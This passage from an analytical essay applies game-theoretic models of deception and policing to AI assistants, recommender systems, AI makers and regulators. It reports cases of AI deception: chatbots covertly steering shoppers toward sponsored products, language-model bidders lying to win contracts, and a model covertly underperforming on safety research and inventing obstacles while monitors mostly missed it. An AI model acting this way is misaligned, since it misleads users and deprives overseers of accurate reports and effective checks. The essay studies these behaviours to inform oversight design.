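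Even a long record doesn't help if customers can't notice that an assistant is steering them. A shopping assistant that steers buyers through its choice of questions can leave them satisfied with an inferior product. They rate the assistant highly, and a platform that promotes highly rated assistants then sends it more customers. Salvi and colleagues could measure their chatbot's steering only by comparing choices across hundreds of people. Individual buyers can't make that comparison, so someone with access to many transactions, such as a regulator or a paid investigator, has to make it.

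## Who checks, at what cost and with what penalty

An investigator who exposes deceivers protects everyone but usually gives up some payoff to do it. Others can enjoy the protection without doing the work. If strategies that earn more spread faster, investigators may disappear even when a population badly needs them.

### Policing a shared pot

In *The evolution of deception*, Stefan Sarkadi and four colleagues simulated 100 players who repeatedly play a game in groups of five. Each member can contribute 1 to a shared pot, which is tripled and divided equally. If all five contribute, each gains 2. If one holds back, that player gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4 each. Players can also sit out and receive 0.3. The pot stands for shared knowledge, and deceivers pretend to add to it by supplying false information.

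Two kinds of player punish open defectors. Peer-punishers spend 0.7 to fine each defector they meet 0.7. Pool-punishers pay 0.7 in every game to maintain a common punishment system, whether or not anyone defects. Both also contribute to the pot, and ordinary contributors pay a small tax to support them.

Neither kind of punisher recognises deceivers. A deceiver's disguise costs nothing when nobody defects openly, but its cost rises with the number of open defectors because they make people suspicious.

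Without deceivers, peer-punishers averaged 99.8% of the population. But once they had driven out the open defectors, they were vulnerable to deceivers, who could then disguise themselves without losing any payoff and take a share of the pot without contributing. When deception was possible, deceivers and open defectors together averaged about 62% of the population.

The researchers then added interrogators, who question players who appear to cooperate. At the default settings, each interrogation has a 50% chance of exposing a deceiver, who then loses 0.8. Some versions of the game had separate interrogators and punishers, while in others a single "hybrid" type did both jobs. Hybrids punished open defectors either through the common system (centralised) or one at a time (decentralised).

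The table shows average population shares over 1,000 simulations. "Contributors" includes everyone who polices the others, and the remaining players stayed out of the game.

| Who does the policing | Contributors, strongest imitation | Free-riders, strongest imitation | Contributors, weaker imitation | Free-riders, weaker imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer- and pool-punishers, no deceivers | over 99% | about 0% | over 99% | about 0% |
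| Peer- and pool-punishers | 20% | 62% | 19% | 62% |
| Pool-punishers and interrogators | 19% | 59% | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and interrogators | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Centralised hybrids | 13% | 60% | 14% | 60% |
| Decentralised hybrids | 77% | 16% | 28% | 49% |

Only the decentralised hybrids restored cooperation, and only when players always copied whoever earned more. Even then the runs varied widely.

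### Why decentralised policing does better

The centralised hybrid loses 0.7 from its payoff in every game, even if there is nobody to punish. In a population of such hybrids, ordinary contributors score about 0.7 higher and soon replace them, which allows deceivers and open defectors to return. The decentralised hybrid loses some payoff for each defector it punishes and each player it questions, so it loses nothing once everybody else is a hybrid too.

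A large group of decentralised hybrids also deters deception. With 99 of them in the population, a lone deceiver loses about 1.6 per game to interrogation, more than the 1 it saves by not contributing. With fewer than about 62 hybrids, the expected loss is smaller than the saving, so a deceiver comes out ahead.

Decentralised hybrids have only a tiny advantage over ordinary contributors. Suppose one ordinary contributor appears among 99 hybrids. It pays about 0.02 per game in tax, and each hybrid spends about 0.02 on questioning it. The hybrids also share the tax, so each ends up ahead by 0.0002. If players always copy whoever earns more, nobody copies the newcomer. Under the Fermi rule with an imitation strength of 1,000, the weaker setting in the study, a hybrid that compares itself with the newcomer copies it about 45% of the time. Once there are two ordinary contributors, the hybrids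 have twice as many contributors to question and earn less than they do, so the contributors spread and deceivers can then spread too.

This makes the result a fragile basis for the researchers' recommendation of decentralised regulation. The underlying argument, that policing survives more easily if it costs little when there is nothing to police, is sounder.

Heavier penalties for deception helped the decentralised hybrids considerably. In the centralised version, the penalty had to exceed 800 (1,000 times its default value) before contributors began to benefit. A higher tax to support policing also promoted decentralised hybrids. In the version without interrogators, however, it promoted deception, because contributors then paid more for punishers who couldn't recognise deceivers.

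None of this worked against perfectly skilled deceivers. In the model, greater skill lowers both the cost of a disguise and the chance of exposure. At maximum skill both are zero, so no number of interrogators can reduce a deceiver's payoff.

### Investigators that never give up

Interrogators in these simulations disappear if they earn too little. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) considers artificial agents that keep the same strategy whatever they earn. All of them tell the truth, and some also check what their partners say.

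The remaining agents choose among deception, truth-telling and investigation, and copy partners who do better. Two agents with the same strategy each score 0. Otherwise, one agent's gain equals the other's loss. In the main simulations, a successful deception is worth 0.5, deceiving costs 0.4, and investigating costs 0.25, which gives these payoffs:

| | Meets a deceiver | Meets a truth-teller | Meets an investigator |
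|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver** | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| **Truth-teller** | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Investigator** | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

Deceivers beat truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers beat investigators because they avoid the cost of checking. The population therefore cycles through the three strategies, but only when the cost of deceiving is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that range deceivers beat everyone, and above it truth-tellers do.

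Song and colleagues placed 900 agents on several kinds of network and fixed the strategy of some at random. On a square lattice, committed truth-tellers made deception more common among the other agents. Deception among the others peaked at 85.1% when committed truth-tellers made up 13% of all agents. Committed investigators had the opposite effect, and truth-telling among the others peaked at 66.0% when they made up 29% of all agents.

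Adding committed truth-tellers, who never change strategy, backfires because deceivers can exploit them indefinitely. Ordinary truth-tellers become scarce when deceivers do well, which limits deception. Committed truth-tellers also do well against investigators, the only agents that keep deceivers in check. Committed investigators lower the payoff of deceivers and raise that of truth-tellers, so the other agents do better by being honest.

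Far fewer committed agents were enough on scale-free networks, where a few agents have far more connections than the rest. Deception reached 88.8% when 2% of agents were committed truth-tellers, and truth-telling reached 74.1% when 1% were committed investigators.

The researchers conclude that adding more committed agents beyond a certain point weakens the effect, but their figures leave this in doubt. When every agent interacted with every other, deception peaked at about 70% with 30% committed truth-tellers, and truth-telling peaked at about 80% with 20% committed investigators. Each pair of numbers adds up to about 100%, as it would if the figures were shares of the whole population and all the uncommitted agents had ended up with the same strategy. The later decline would then only reflect there being fewer uncommitted agents.

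Once committed truth-tellers exceed 30% of a fully connected population, deceivers always earn more than investigators, so investigators die out and the uncommitted agents all become deceivers. Once committed investigators exceed 20%, truth-tellers always earn more than deceivers, and the uncommitted agents all become honest. Adding more committed agents would not reverse either outcome.

Song and colleagues report that penalizing exposed deceivers didn't stop the cycles. But in their formula, raising the penalty setting from 0 to 0.8 reduces a deceiver's loss to an investigator from 0.15 to 0.03, so the simulations don't show what would happen if a penalty increased that loss. The simulations also assume that investigators never make mistakes.

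### When agents want to beat their partners

The payoffs in this game measure an agent's advantage over its partner. A truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator only because the investigator wasted that much on a check. Two honest agents score 0, and so do two deceivers, so the game can show which strategies spread but not whether honesty makes a population better off.

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024), which introduced the game, found that deception was evolutionarily stable only when agents cared about doing better than others, rather than solely about their own payoffs.

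A player who wants to outscore its partner is harder to deter than one who cares only about its own payoff. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator gives up 1 so that its partner receives 2. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains a player 1, and a penalty above 1 will deter a player who cares only about its own payoff, provided the penalty is certain. But defecting also deprives the partner of 2, so it shifts the difference between their payoffs by 3 in the defector's favor. A player who cares only about that difference will keep defecting unless the penalty exceeds 3.

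### Users and AI makers

In these games any player can become an investigator or a deceiver. People who use AI systems and companies that make them have different choices, so Bashir and colleagues gave each side its own strategies. A maker produces either a safe system or an unsafe one. Safety costs the maker c, and a maker of an unsafe system pays a penalty v each time someone uses it. Users choose among five strategies:

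- Unconditional adopters always use the system and never check it.
- Non-adopters never use it.
- Tit-for-tat users try it, check it in every round, and stop using it if it is unsafe.
- Trusters start in the same way but check only a quarter of the time once they have seen three safe rounds in a row.
- Distrusters also start in the same way, but after three unsafe rounds in a row they give up on the system and look at it again only a quarter of the time.

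Users and makers interact for ten rounds. Each side gains 4 when a user adopts a safe system, while an unsafe system harms the user by 0.8. With c = 0.5, the average payoffs per round are:

| User | User's payoff, safe maker | User's payoff, unsafe maker | Safe maker's payoff | Unsafe maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional adopter | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 4 − v |
| Non-adopter | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
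| Tit-for-tat | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | (4 − v)/10 |
| Truster | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | (4 − v)/10 |
| Distruster | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | (4 − v)/10 |

All three kinds of user who check will use an unsafe system only once, so its maker earns at most 0.4 per round from them, compared with 3.5 for a safe maker. These users give makers a strong reason to be safe even without a penalty.

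Unconditional adopters use a system whether or not it is safe, so an unsafe maker earns 4 − v from them in every round, where v is the penalty. Making the system safe gives the maker a higher payoff only if v exceeds 0.5, the cost of doing so.

Once makers build safe systems, however, unconditional adopters earn more than users who check, just as unconditional cooperators earn more than trusters. As checking declines, makers face more users who would never notice an unsafe system.

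Only some users need to check. If a share k of users check and the rest adopt unconditionally, an unsafe maker earns (4 − v)(1 − 0.9k) on average, where v is the penalty. Without a penalty, safe makers do at least as well if about 14% of users check. This share falls to 11% with a penalty of 0.1 and to 6% with a penalty of 0.3, and a penalty above 0.5 makes checks unnecessary. Users who check protect everyone else, as informed investors do in the trust game, but each of them would earn more by leaving the checking to others.

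### Three places a population can end up

Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can be stable in very large populations:

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and makers are unsafe | Unsafe systems harm users |
| Everyone adopts without checking, and makers are unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit users, and v is less than c |
| Everyone adopts without checking, and makers are safe | v is greater than c |

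When unsafe systems harm users, the outcome in which makers build unsafe systems and nobody uses them is stable however large the penalty. The penalty applies only if somebody uses the system. If nobody does, a safe maker loses 0.5 per round and an unsafe one loses nothing. A penalty above 0.5 can therefore keep makers building safe systems while people use them, but it can't by itself bring users back once they have left.

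Checks that lower the payoff only slightly can help there because they make trying a system less risky. With the payoffs above, unconditional adoption beats staying away only if more than about 17% of makers are safe. If a check subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, a distruster gains from trying systems when only a little over 3% of makers are safe.

The second outcome is possible because users may prefer an unsafe system to none, even if nobody deceives them. They have no reason to give up a product that still benefits them, and its maker has no reason to spend more on safety.

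### Cycles and collapse

Bashir and colleagues tracked how populations moved between these outcomes with a penalty of only 0.1. Each run began with equal shares of all the strategies. When the cost of checking was low, makers quickly became safe and distrusters became the most common type of user.

When checking reduced a user's payoff by 0.5, the population cycled. Makers became safe, users stopped checking, and unsafe makers then spread until users started to check again. Unsafe makers do better than safe ones when fewer than 11% of users check, but users do better by checking than by adopting unconditionally only when more than half of makers are unsafe. The population therefore circles around a point at which 11% of users check and 49% of makers are safe. The paper's list of possible equilibria omits this point.

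When a check cost 1, cooperation collapsed. Checking then beats unconditional adoption only if more than about 80% of makers are unsafe, and staying away beats unconditional adoption once about 83% are. This leaves users little room to start checking before they give up. In the simulations, unconditional adopters spread first, makers exploited them, and adoption then fell toward zero.

Chance can change the results in smaller populations. With 100 users and 100 makers, trusters and distrusters were common when a check cost less than about 0.2. Adding these two strategies to the model increased adoption at every checking cost tested. Under heavy penalties, most users adopted without checking.

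Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own successes and failures and occasionally tries something at random. Cooperation then survived higher checking costs. When agents chose at random 1% of the time, makers mostly stayed safe at a checking cost of 1 but became unsafe at a cost of 2. When agents chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of makers were still safe at a cost of 2.

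Random choices help sustain checking because three of the five user strategies involve it. If agents choose at random 10% of the time, about 6% of users will check even if none of them thinks it worthwhile. When agents learned faster and experimented less, checking died out, and all makers were unsafe at a checking cost of 1.

### Makers that change once users trust them

Makers in this model are either always safe or always unsafe, so a single check in the first round reveals which kind a maker is. A truster's later checks lower its payoff but never catch anyone. The model therefore can't represent a maker that behaves well until users stop checking, like the late defector in Han and colleagues' model.

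Suppose a maker provides a safe system for three rounds and then switches to an unsafe one, with the penalty still at 0.1. Against a truster who checks a quarter of the time, it gets about 3.5 unsafe rounds on average before a check reveals the change. It earns about 2.4 per round, compared with 0.39 for a maker that is unsafe from the start. A safe maker earns more, 3.5 per round, so these trusters can deter switching. But if all other users adopt unconditionally, about 20% of users have to be trusters, nearly twice the share needed when makers can't switch. Trusters who checked less than about 4% of the time would not deter switching at all.

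Penalties are also more reliable in this model than they are likely to be in practice. An unsafe maker is penalized v every time someone uses its system, even if the user never checks, so someone else must be detecting every violation. If a regulator caught only 10% of violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 5, which is more than the 4 a maker earns from each use.

### Regulators who cut corners

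A regulator may also save effort by not checking. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI makers and regulators as three populations whose members copy their most successful peers. Regulators can enforce the rules or cut corners. They receive funding whenever users adopt AI, so they could represent private auditors that earn more as the market grows.

If a share x of users adopt and a share z of regulators enforce the rules, a maker expects to pay a penalty of v·x·z for being unsafe. It does better by being safe only if

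v · x · z > c

With c = 0.5 and v = 2, a quarter of regulators have to enforce the rules even if every user adopts. But in the basic model a regulator always earns more by cutting corners, because enforcement takes effort and brings no extra funding. Eventually no regulator enforces the rules (z = 0), so the size of the penalty no longer matters.

One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues considered is to reward regulators who catch unsafe makers. Suppose that enforcement costs a regulator 0.5, each catch brings it a net reward of 2, and every user adopts. Enforcement is then worthwhile for the regulator only while more than a quarter of makers are unsafe. If the unsafe share falls below that, regulators catch too few makers to cover their costs and return to cutting corners.

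This remedy can therefore produce some safe development and some adoption, but only if some makers remain unsafe and users are willing to accept that risk. If a quarter of makers are unsafe, users gain from adopting only if the harm from an unsafe system is less than three times the benefit from a safe one. Accordingly, Alalawi and colleagues found that rewards work only when AI isn't too risky for its users.

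The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, so that a regulator that cuts corners loses its funding. If funding is worth 1 and enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator does better by enforcing the rules as long as more than half of users would adopt on that basis. This holds even when every maker is already safe, so the incentive to enforce doesn't depend on there being violators. The remedy can sustain both safety and adoption if enforcement isn't too expensive.

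Relying on regulators means that users have to check the regulators instead of the makers. In the model, everyone knows each regulator's reputation without spending money or effort to learn it. In practice, users would find it hard to tell an auditor who looked carefully and found nothing from one who hardly looked.

### Media that investigate or guess

Journalists sometimes uncover what users and regulators miss. For example, the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to confidential recordings made by its voice assistant, Siri. Apple apologised and began to ask users for permission. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and examines whether such reports could keep AI development safe without any formal penalty.

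Users in their model can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two kinds of media. Reliable outlets investigate makers and judge them correctly with probability q, but users have to pay ε for their reports. Other outlets are free and guess at random. If every user follows reliable outlets, a safe maker earns q·b − c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b, so safety pays if

(2q − 1)b > c

Reports need to be right a little more than 56% of the time when b = 4 and c = 0.5, but more than 75% of the time if b drops to 1. Makers with small margins therefore need more accurate scrutiny, because a mistaken report can take away most of what they hoped to gain by being safe.

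Users also need a reason to pay for reports. Suppose that a safe system benefits a user by 4 and an unsafe one harms the user by 6. Whatever the mix of safe and unsafe makers, a report that is right 90% of the time is worth at most 1.92 to the user, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth at most 0.48. In the simulations, too, media had to be more accurate when their reports cost more. Cooperation collapsed when reports were too unreliable, or when either reports or safety cost too much.

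Media scrutiny, like users' own checking, reduces demand for itself when it succeeds. When every maker is safe, a user who follows a reliable outlet still pays for the report and occasionally misses a good product because of a false warning. Users then do better by ignoring the media and adopting everything, which lets unsafe makers succeed again.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues keep the quality of each outlet fixed, so a reliable outlet can't save money by investigating less. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) lets commentators choose whether to investigate, and they can investigate either makers or regulators. When they investigate regulators, they can supply the reputations that Alalawi and colleagues' second remedy depends on. The study concludes that effective governance depends on managing the incentives and costs of good commentary. A commentator who earns the same without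 investigating has little reason to investigate, just as a regulator has little reason to enforce the rules if its funding doesn't depend on doing so.

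## How well the models fit recommender systems and assistants

Evolutionary models of cooperation usually assume that partners meet again or leave a record, that a cheated player can withdraw, and that somebody can discover the harm. Many also assume that an agent can't tell when someone is checking it, and that players copy whichever strategies succeed. AI assistants and recommender systems, which choose the products, films or posts that people see, fit some of these assumptions much better than others.

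### Repeated contact

A repeated game seems to suit shopping sites and chatbots because people return to them for years, but the only rounds that matter are those in which the assistant could gain by cheating. Someone who talks to an assistant every day but books only about ten flights through it plays about ten rounds of the booking game. With b = 2 and c = 1, the user then needs about an 11% chance of catching each act of cheating to deter it, compared with 2% over 50 rounds.

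The experiments with assistants don't show what happens with repeated use. Each participant in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues chose one book in one session. The researchers suggest that repeated use could strengthen persuasion as people come to trust the chatbot, or could make them more sceptical. A long relationship would protect users only if it made them more sceptical.

The partner may also change between rounds. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking test on GPT-4o, it recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, while the original results by Wu and colleagues imply a rate of about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had altered the model but kept the name. This change would have benefited users, but the next one might not, and users could not predict it from their experience with the old version. A maker can also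 change every user's assistant on the same day, whereas the late defectors in Han and colleagues' model defect against their partners one at a time.

### What users do instead of leaving

In the models, a player who discovers cheating stops cooperating. But users of recommender systems often stay on the platform and control what it learns about them, for instance by not "liking" a song they enjoy because they don't want more by the same artist. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2022) treats this as a game in which the platform and the user take turns, with the platform choosing what to recommend and the user choosing what to click.

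A user behaves *truthfully* by choosing whatever is best at that moment, given the current recommendations. The user *trusts* the platform if always behaving truthfully is also the best long-run strategy. Han and colleagues instead define trust as checking less often.

In one example, a platform recommends three films at a time and earns 1 for each film the user watches. The user is sometimes in the mood for comedies and sometimes for dramas, and never enjoys a mixture of the two. If the user clicks truthfully, a platform that assumes everyone has a single taste may conclude that this user likes mixtures and recommend films the user won't watch.

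Suppose the user wants a comedy on 60% of visits. The user can click only on comedies, get three of them on every visit, and watch them when in the mood for comedy. The platform earns 1.8 per visit on average. If it lets users state their mood, it can recommend three suitable films and earn 3 on every visit, and the user no longer has a reason to hide a liking for dramas.

In another example, a user wants to keep one fact private, such as their height. Truthful clicks would eventually reveal it, so the user avoids anything related to it, and all the recommendations get worse. The platform can restore trust by recommending only items unrelated to the private fact. It learns less in the short term but gets truthful data about everything else.

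Distrust therefore hurts the platform less than losing the user would. In the film example, distrust reduces the platform's earnings by 40%. If a user who caught an assistant cheating reduced its future earnings by 40% instead of ending the relationship, the detection rate needed to deter cheating over 50 rounds would rise from about 2% to 5%.

Cen and colleagues offer no data, and their argument applies only to users who realise that honest clicks lead to bad recommendations. A platform that steers users without their noticing gets both their honest data and the sponsor's money. *On Stackelberg Signaling and its Impact on Receiver's Trust* (2020) models a game in which users can learn from experience that they were misled. The recommender moves first and may present manipulated information. The user, who may have different beliefs about the options, then decides how far to believe it. The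 paper analyses when trust deteriorates as the user experiences the chosen option's actual value. Users can judge a film once they have watched it, but they may never find out that they overpaid for a flight.

Other users can also make it harder to leave. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, compares people who verify what an AI system tells them with people who simply accept it. Accepting it saves time, so each person gains by doing so, but errors spread when everyone does. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma among users and writes the value of relying on AI as

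P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people who do so, P(n) is the quality of their results, C is the effort involved, and r is the gain from working the same way as others. Someone who gets results two-thirds as good for a third of the effort doubles the first term. Hila argues that quality eventually falls as n grows, because errors accumulate and people lose the skill to catch them. The second term keeps growing, though, so people may stay with a system that serves them badly.

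In Bashir and colleagues' user–maker model, by contrast, a user who stays away earns zero whatever everyone else does. If users lose more by leaving when more of the others stay, fewer will leave after discovering harm, and makers will have less reason to fear discovery. Hila's model is not based on data either, so the size of r for real assistants is unknown.

### Whether users notice the harm

The full results of the bookshop experiment show how much detection depends on the way a system promotes its sponsors:

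| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

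In the search condition, Salvi and colleagues imitated the paid placement common on sites such as Amazon and Google Shopping. Hardly anyone could say which books the site favoured, but people chose those books only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

The labelled condition is a bigger problem for the models, which assume that players respond to what they detect. The warning and labels nearly doubled people's accuracy, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. That share fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

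Telling participants afterwards which books were sponsored changed few of their choices. They had first chosen between keeping their book and taking $1 instead, and 30% to 39% kept it, depending on the condition. After the disclosure, they chose again. In the three conditions with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly a seventh.

Suppose 22.3% of an assistant's users discover its bias, as in the unlabelled condition, and a seventh of them leave as a result. The effective detection rate m would then be about 3%. With b = 2 and c = 1, that rate would deter cheating only in relationships of more than about 32 rounds. However, exchanging a book for a dollar differs from abandoning an assistant, and the experiment didn't measure whether people would use the chatbot again.

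People may also have reacted weakly because the chatbot did them little harm. The researchers took the books from readers' lists of the best of the decade and chose the sponsored ones at random. People who used the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. In the donation game, a defector withholds the whole benefit b. Recommending a flight at twice the price is much closer to that than recommending a different well-liked novel.

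People in all the chatbot conditions were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search engine, so customer ratings would not have exposed the chatbot. The chatbot users were no more confident than the search engine users that the book would suit them.

Fact-checking would also have found little, because outright false claims were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The best predictors that a shopper would choose a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A shopper who verified every claim about the recommended book would have missed both tactics. The researchers didn't vary these tactics experimentally, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices.

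Users also can't tell from the quality of an assistant's other work that it has been told to advertise. In *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), instructions to include advertising lowered a chatbot's scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

### When a good answer hides a bad question

Some steering leaves no trace in the conversation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* gives the example of two pairs of headphones, A and B, with the same battery life. B is more comfortable, and A is better on a third attribute. An assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The buyer says comfort, so the assistant recommends B.

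For a buyer who cares most about comfort, B is worth 0.80 and A 0.53. For one who cares most about the third attribute, B is worth 0.52 and A 0.76. If both care more about comfort than battery life, they give the same truthful answer and get the same recommendation, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Nobody can tell from the conversation alone whether it was right for a given buyer. This is close to what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation, because an assistant that chose the question to favour B would look the same as one that chose it innocently.

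The paper tests this with simulated buyers in 40 cases. The language model that generated the questions had information about which product was sponsored, but the recommender system did not. With neutral questions, the system recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When the language model had instructions to cover the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The buyer was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

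A second language model then reviewed 20 of the steered conversations. It judged the recommendation consistent with the buyer's answer in all 20, including five in which the buyer had lost a noticeable amount. But when it checked whether the question covered the main trade-off, it found fault with all 20. The chance q that a disguise works therefore depends on what the checker examines as well as on the disguise.

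The test is weak evidence of how often real assistants steer users. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit from a sale changed none of the recommendations. Steering appeared only with explicit instructions to leave out the rival's strength. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, by contrast, gentle encouragement led most language models to favour the sponsor.

Even less is known about how often people check an assistant's answers. Hila describes a range of users, from those who work through the reasoning themselves to those who accept answers by default. Users move along this range as they gain trust, notice errors or tire of the effort. Those who check only when the stakes are high resemble the trusters in Han and colleagues' model, but Hila doesn't estimate how many users behave in each way. Maier and colleagues showed that asking for a comparison table almost eliminates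 sponsored flight recommendations, but they didn't show how many people would think to ask for one. The case for occasional checking therefore depends on a checking rate, p, that has not been measured for everyday use of assistants.

### Agents that behave differently when checked

Random checks deter cheating only if the agent can't predict them. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examines the advertising that AI agents encounter in practice. The researchers contacted servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents call outside services such as a shop's search tool. Of the 101,363 servers that responded, only 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising.

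An agent would have struggled to recognise the ads that did appear. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% were explicitly labelled "sponsored", and 64.9% had links that hid their destination. Many of the ads were ordinary links that earned the server's operator a commission. A commission gives the operator a motive to favour a product but doesn't show that the operator did so.

The ads also changed with the question. Repeating a question returned almost the same ads (a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical). Adding an intention to buy, or asking a narrower question about the same subject, lowered the similarity by 0.40. An inspector who asks neutral questions may therefore see different ads than a shopper's agent does, even if the operator is not trying to evade inspection.

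An operator who wanted to evade the researchers' software could easily have done so, because it gave its name when it first contacted each server. Pouryousef and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound for other reasons, including that 159,724 servers required credentials.

A language model can also put less effort into some tasks without telling anyone. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles in some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

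This is a clear case of hidden action. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and a single failed item would not have revealed it, because the model failed most items under either description. Even if every item were an independent test, an investigator would need about 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%, and ordinary users can't run that comparison.

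The case fits the donation game less well in other respects. A defector in that game saves c, but it is hard to say what GPT-6 Astra gained. OpenAI found that the drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. The company thinks that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. A penalty for low effort might therefore affect the model differently from a player who cares only about payoffs.

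Checks can also fail when the agent does nothing to interfere with them. In an early version of Maier and colleagues' study, the language model that judged the answers also had access to the booking assistant's private reasoning. When the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, while Wu and colleagues had found about 96%. Models of reputation typically assume that observers misread a few percent of what they see, but here giving the judge access to the private reasoning reversed the result.

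### Makers that copy what pays

Advertising has spread quickly among the makers of assistants, though not to all of them. Google includes ads in its AI-generated search summaries by default, while Anthropic says its assistant Claude will remain ad-free (Qiu and Mei, 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand (OpenAI, 2026). Maier and colleagues cite reports that within six weeks the test was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

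An assistant can carry ads without defecting. ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers, and OpenAI says the answers remain "independent and unbiased". If that is true, the assistant still serves its user. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit with 91 simulated accounts, confirmed that the ads are separate from the text of the answers. It also found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, as Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports. Advertisers could still influence the answers even when the ads are placed separately. To test for this, an auditor would have to compare answers to the same questions with and without an advertiser's involvement.

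The models also assume many makers, whereas only a few companies produce the leading assistants. The replicator dynamics assume a very large population, and the finite-population models usually have about 100 makers. Chance has much more influence in small populations. In the one-round donation game with β = 0.1, a lone cooperator has almost no chance of taking over from 99 defectors, but about an 11% chance of taking over from five. The decisions of one or two companies could therefore matter more than average payoffs. Tool servers have many small operators, so they are closer to the models' large populations, and very few of them carry ads so far.

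### Language models that revise their own strategies

*Evolving Deception* examines more directly whether competition favours deceit. Two language-model agents bid for a contract from a client, also a language model. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could do the work for $3,500 but would need 21 days, and the other could finish in ten days but would charge at least $6,500. Neither bidder can honestly promise to meet both conditions.

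The client sees only what the bidders write. A separate model compares their statements with the facts, but its findings don't affect who wins. After a session of five rounds, one of the bidders reflects on what happened and rewrites its own strategy once. When the instructions said nothing about deception, the results across 50 scenarios were:

| Bidder | Win rate, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
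|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Competition made all six more deceptive, but they had already been lying in at least 84% of sessions before revising anything.

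The increase in win rates is harder to interpret. The "before" figures come from contests in which each bidder wrote a single proposal. Qwen won 8% of these as the first bidder and 4% as the second, although the client was supposed to choose one of the two every time. In the live debates, the two bidders' win rates do add up to 100%. The low "before" figures may therefore reflect how the single-proposal contests were run, and the real improvement could be much smaller.

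On a smaller set of ten scenarios, Gemini won every contest when told to win without lying, though it still said something false in about 40% of its turns. Strategies steered toward deception transferred better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of its contests after being guided toward deception, but 67% after being guided toward honesty.

The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a population of deceivers could resist a small group using any other strategy. The experiment doesn't test this, because it has no population and only one agent revises its strategy. It also rewards only winning. The client never learns that the website was late or over budget, and no later client hears about it. In the models' terms, m and the penalty v are both zero, and most of the models also predict deception under those conditions. An informative next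 test would let clients discover the truth after some contracts and warn others, to measure how high m must be before the agents become more honest.

Training can also change behaviour without any company copying another. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance grew during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on practice tasks. The company didn't find the exact cause, so nobody yet knows whether training rewarded the underperformance or produced it as a side effect.

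### Disclosure rules

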